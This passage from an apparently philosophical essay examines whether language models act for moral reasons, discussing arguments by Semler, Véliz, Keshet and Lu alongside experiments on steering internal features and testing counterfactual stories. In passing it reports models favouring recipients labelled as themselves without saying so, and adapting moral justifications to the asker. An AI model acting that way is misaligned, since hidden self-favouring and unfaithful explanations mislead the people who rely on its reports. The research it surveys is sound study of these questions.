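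Semler's best reply is that a desire can be defined by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. A robot could then want other people to be well off without getting any pleasure from it. Psychopaths also have trouble governing their own behaviour, so their lack of feeling may not explain their conduct.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing could motivate a zombie. It is less effective against someone who thinks that caring partly consists of feeling, because they can accept everything about the zombie's behaviour and still deny that it cares. But Véliz also allows that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour if they have some sense of what pain is like. It is unclear why a little experience of pain should make such different kinds of suffering understandable when extensive knowledge about suffering cannot.

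In Tennant and colleagues' simulated conversations, a relevant new fact was enough to change the models' recommendations. This makes part of the case against algorithms out of date. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that one can only program it differently. The changes in the models' recommendations may not be persuasion in the full sense, but it is no longer obvious from behaviour alone that models can't be persuaded.

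Véliz also worries that people who design and deploy algorithms will escape blame if we treat the algorithms as moral agents. This is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it isn't evidence about whether a model acts for moral reasons. Someone who accepts Rowlands's distinction can say that a model might do so without being accountable for what it does.

### The right reasons in war

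*Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) summarises two arguments that Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made against autonomous weapons in 2015. The first is that machines can only follow codes, and human moral judgement cannot be reduced to a code. The second is that even a weapon that always made the right decision would not make it for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all. Similarly, a soldier who spares a surrendering enemy only because his gun has jammed does the right thing but deserves no credit for mercy.

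The argument about codes assumes that a machine can apply only rules that someone could write down. This describes many earlier systems reasonably well, but it doesn't fit language models. Engineers write the software that trains and runs a model, but its moral verdicts come from billions of learned numbers that nobody can translate into a rulebook. Semler adds that if codes are the problem, the cause is how engineers program machines, not the machines' lack of consciousness.

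The argument about reasons assumes that no machine could have the mental states needed to act for a reason. Semler replies that if a robot believes helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right, it acts for a moral reason when it helps. This reply works if a state counts as a belief or desire because of what it does in a system. Whether a particular weapon or model has beliefs and desires would then be an empirical question, and the 2015 claim that no machine could ever act for reasons would be too strong. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument as a matter of principle.

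Madock objects that the 2015 argument would condemn the use of robots even if they fought every war in a zone without people, where nobody would get hurt. This is a reason to doubt that using such weapons is always wrong, but it doesn't show that the robots act for reasons.

### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues against moral responsibility in language models:

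1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor this ability, so they lack free will in that sense.
5. Therefore they are not morally responsible.

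A state has intentionality if it is about something, and that intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to the system that has it. When someone sees a yard and thinks there is a dog in it, the thought is about a dog, and the person is mistaken if no dog is there. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's output is like the thermometer's reading.

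Keshet is right that drawing a token at random from a list of probabilities isn't a choice. But a developer can turn off the randomness and have the model always produce the most probable token, and we would still have to ask whether the model acts for moral reasons. If a model gives "help" a probability of 90%, we need to know why that probability is so high.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Keshet supports it by describing how a model learns to predict the next token in human text, without generating its own. This is accurate for the first stage of training, but in later reinforcement learning a model generates its own replies, and the training adjusts it according to how well they score. In any case, we cannot infer everything a system learned just from what it was rewarded for.

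Keshet also denies that models respond to reasons. *Against Coercion* defends the opposite view, partly because it sets a lower standard. An agent need only recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and act on it, in at least some situations. The paper argues that models must track what users want to deal with them, and asks why a system that responds to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own. That inference needs more support, because a con artist pays close attention to what his victims want without taking their wishes as reasons to treat them well.

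The point about commitment is easier to test. In Keshet's example, a model generates a statement that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, and it has no capacity to reconcile the two. A researcher could show the model both answers and check whether it revises one and whether the revision affects its later behaviour.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a more general behavioural test. An agent committed to a norm may fail to follow it, but when the agent's own limits change, it should change how it thinks so that it still follows the norm as well as it can. For example, an agent committed to fairness that loses half its working memory should look for a simpler way to be fair.

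The agents in Choudhury and colleagues' study behaved in a roughly similar way when they had fewer turns. They completed nearly all of their own tasks but stopped helping the other agent, which suggests a strong commitment to their assigned work and a weak one to the other agent. However, the limit on turns was imposed on them, and they may also have been following the review rule.

Keshet could reply that passing such a test shows only that a model functions like a committed agent. But then no behaviour could count against the fourth premise, and looking inside the model may not help either. Fleig-Goldstein argues that current methods can't reliably read beliefs from a model's internal activity, since tools that seem to detect them can fail when a researcher negates a sentence. This makes it hard to establish either that models have beliefs or that they lack them.

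### Changing one morally relevant fact

We can gather some evidence about what influences a model's behaviour without settling these disputes. The simplest way is Haas and colleagues' method of changing one relevant fact at a time. Semler gives the example of someone who divides money between two people and would divide it differently if one had stolen from the other.

To test a model this way, an experimenter could write three versions of the story. In the first, Tom takes an envelope of cash from Maya's desk without asking. In the second, he takes it with her permission, and in the third, he takes an empty envelope that she has thrown away. If the model gives Tom less only in the first version, across many wordings, it is probably responding to the theft. The story should not contain the word "stole", because the model may have learned to associate that word with punishment.

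This kind of result is mainly evidence about sensitivity, and also about control in Semler's sense, which includes the ability to decide differently when the reasons differ. But it does not show that moral reasons played the right causal role in the decision. The shopkeeper whose nerves made him honest also treated customers differently according to a morally relevant fact, without trying to be fair.

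### Asking for the reason

Researchers can ask a model why it made a choice, which they cannot do with an animal. But even people can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a plausible reason for what they did instead of observing the real one.

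The text used to train language models contains a great many plausible reasons. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, and evidence of gaps between the principles that models endorse and their judgements about particular cases. Stated reasons can also leave out an influence. Cassel and colleagues switched the labels on recipients and found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured those labelled as Claude. Someone who relied on the model's explanations could have missed this preference.

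A model can give an excellent reason for helping that had nothing to do with why it helped, so the quality of its explanation doesn't show whether it acted for moral reasons. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, people sometimes rate models' moral justifications at least as highly as those of professional ethicists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that such ratings evaluate the output and do not show moral understanding in the model.

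An explanation that the model writes after choosing can't have caused the choice, but one that it writes beforehand may have. Researchers can't edit a person's private thoughts, but they could edit the model's explanation to check whether it has an effect, as with the emotion ratings in the punishment game. For example, they could change "she needs the money more than I do" to "we need it equally". If the gift stays the same, the explanation probably didn't affect it.

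Without such an edit, a model's stated reasons are mainly evidence about its concepts and understanding. A model that explains why an unfamiliar act is wrong, and then applies the explanation to a new case, has some of the abilities on Semler's list. But the facsimile problem remains, because the model may be imitating explanations it has read. The explanation also doesn't show whether the stated reason caused the model's response.

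### Intervening on internal activity

Researchers can test the causal role more directly by changing a model's internal activity without changing the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the dictator game. The model gave an average of 46.4% of the money with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous, and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish.

The researchers selected 2,048 internal features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts, and checked them against eight other pairs of prompts with different sums and wordings. They then sorted many of these features by the tasks in which they were most active. One group of 328 was relatively active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, and another of 327 in more direct judgements, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative.

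They next gave the model the generous prompt but set some of its features to the values they had under the selfish one.

| Features changed | Fall in the average gift |
|---|---|
| Features linked to multi-step reasoning | 10.3 percentage points |
| Features linked to direct judgements | 1.0 |
| Random sample of the unclassified features | 0.6 |

Changing the features linked to reasoning closed over a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing an equally large random sample of features had almost no effect, so the fall was not just a result of disturbing the model.

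Zhang and colleagues tried a related adjustment in other games, where it sometimes had large effects. In the trust game, the model gave away 16.4% of its money without the adjustment, 43.2% when they pushed it in the generous direction, and 2.8% when they pushed it in the selfish direction. The adjustment barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't simply make the model produce larger or smaller numbers.

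This is good evidence that particular internal features influence how much this model gives, but much weaker evidence that those features represent a moral reason. The researchers found them by changing "generous" to "selfish", which changes the character the model should play but not the recipient's situation, and an actor can play a generous man without caring who gets the money.

Researchers could run a closer test using two prompts that differ only in whether the recipient needs the money. They could find the model's internal features whose values differ between the prompts and swap those values. If the model then gave as though the recipient's need had changed, this would be evidence that a representation of need was influencing the gift. The test would not show whether the model understood why need matters.

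The study also bears on whether anything like an emotion drives giving. Changing features associated with words such as "hate" and "sad" had little effect on the gifts, while changing features associated with words such as "minimal" and "equal" had a substantial effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many negative features may relate to avoiding feelings such as guilt. But if avoiding guilt explained the gifts, changing those features should have had a larger effect. This model's gifts therefore don't seem to depend on anything like the emotions that Rowlands and Monsó describe, although a list of associated words is a rough guide to what a feature does.

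Other research shows that emotion-like states can influence what models write. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes patterns of internal activity associated with particular emotions in nine models from five families. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the models' output at every size the researchers tested this way, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model).

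In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activity towards joy or anger. Three blinded raters agreed unanimously that the tone had shifted as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. A push that strong would be uninformative in a helping experiment, because a model that can no longer write coherently may also stop helping.

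These two studies show that a model's states can play part of the causal role that emotions play in people. But the studies concern the emotional character of text, and a moral emotion in Monsó's sense would also have to be about another individual's distress and include an urge to help. To look for one, researchers could test whether a recipient's distress activates the state, and whether suppressing the state reduces helping without harming the model's other abilities. Even a positive result would not show whether the model feels anything, which matters to Véliz but not to Semler.

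### The training objection

A sceptic may accept this evidence and still say that a model helps only because developers trained it to. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly distinguishes ethics that designers impose on an AI system from ethics of the system's own. To have its own ethics, a system must work out for itself which principles to follow, intend to do right on the basis of those principles, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models don't meet this standard.

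But people's moral dispositions also have outside causes. Parents praise children for sharing, and evolution favoured ancestors who looked after their young. When a father comforts his crying daughter, his upbringing and evolution help explain why he is disposed to comfort her, while her crying explains why he does it now. These explanations are compatible, so her distress can still be his reason.

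An agent that helps because of its training may still be responding to another agent's need. Suppose a developer rewards one copy of a model for helping whenever another agent asks, and a second copy for helping only when the other agent needs it. Both copies help because of their training, but they may have learned to respond to different things. An experimenter could find out by having an agent ask for help it doesn't need. The objection that they help only because they were trained to applies equally to both copies, so it can't show that need plays no part in what either of them does.

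Lu's conditions would also exclude many people if we used them as a test of acting for moral reasons. Few people work out their own moral principles, and Huckleberry Finn helps Jim while believing it is wrong. Lu's narrower aim is to identify when an AI system has an ethical standpoint of its own. A model could lack such a standpoint and still respond to someone's suffering, much as a kind child does before she has any moral theory.

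The parallel with upbringing is weaker in other respects. Human raters judge a model's replies, so training can reward it for seeming considerate whether or not anyone benefits. Children also learn to please their parents, but they live with the people they help and hurt, and they have feelings to draw on. We also know that most children grow into adults who can act for moral reasons. We have no such knowledge about models, and their training may include situations much like those in the tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model acts for moral reasons than that a child does.

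A model's dispositions can also be much easier to reverse than a person's. A self-interested persona ended all cooperation in two of the models Bin Tareaf tested. If a woman's kindness disappeared whenever someone told her to be selfish, we would doubt that other people's needs had ever mattered much to her. But the models may have treated the persona as a part to play, so a more revealing test would be whether they still followed it when an agent outside the game stood to lose something.

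Finally, a child can grow up and reject what her parents taught her, while developers can keep retraining a model until it behaves as they want. This difference matters for Lu's question of whether a model's values are its own, and is a strong reason to hold developers responsible for what their models do. But it doesn't settle whether a model acted because of someone's need on a particular occasion, just as a strict upbringing doesn't settle this for a child.
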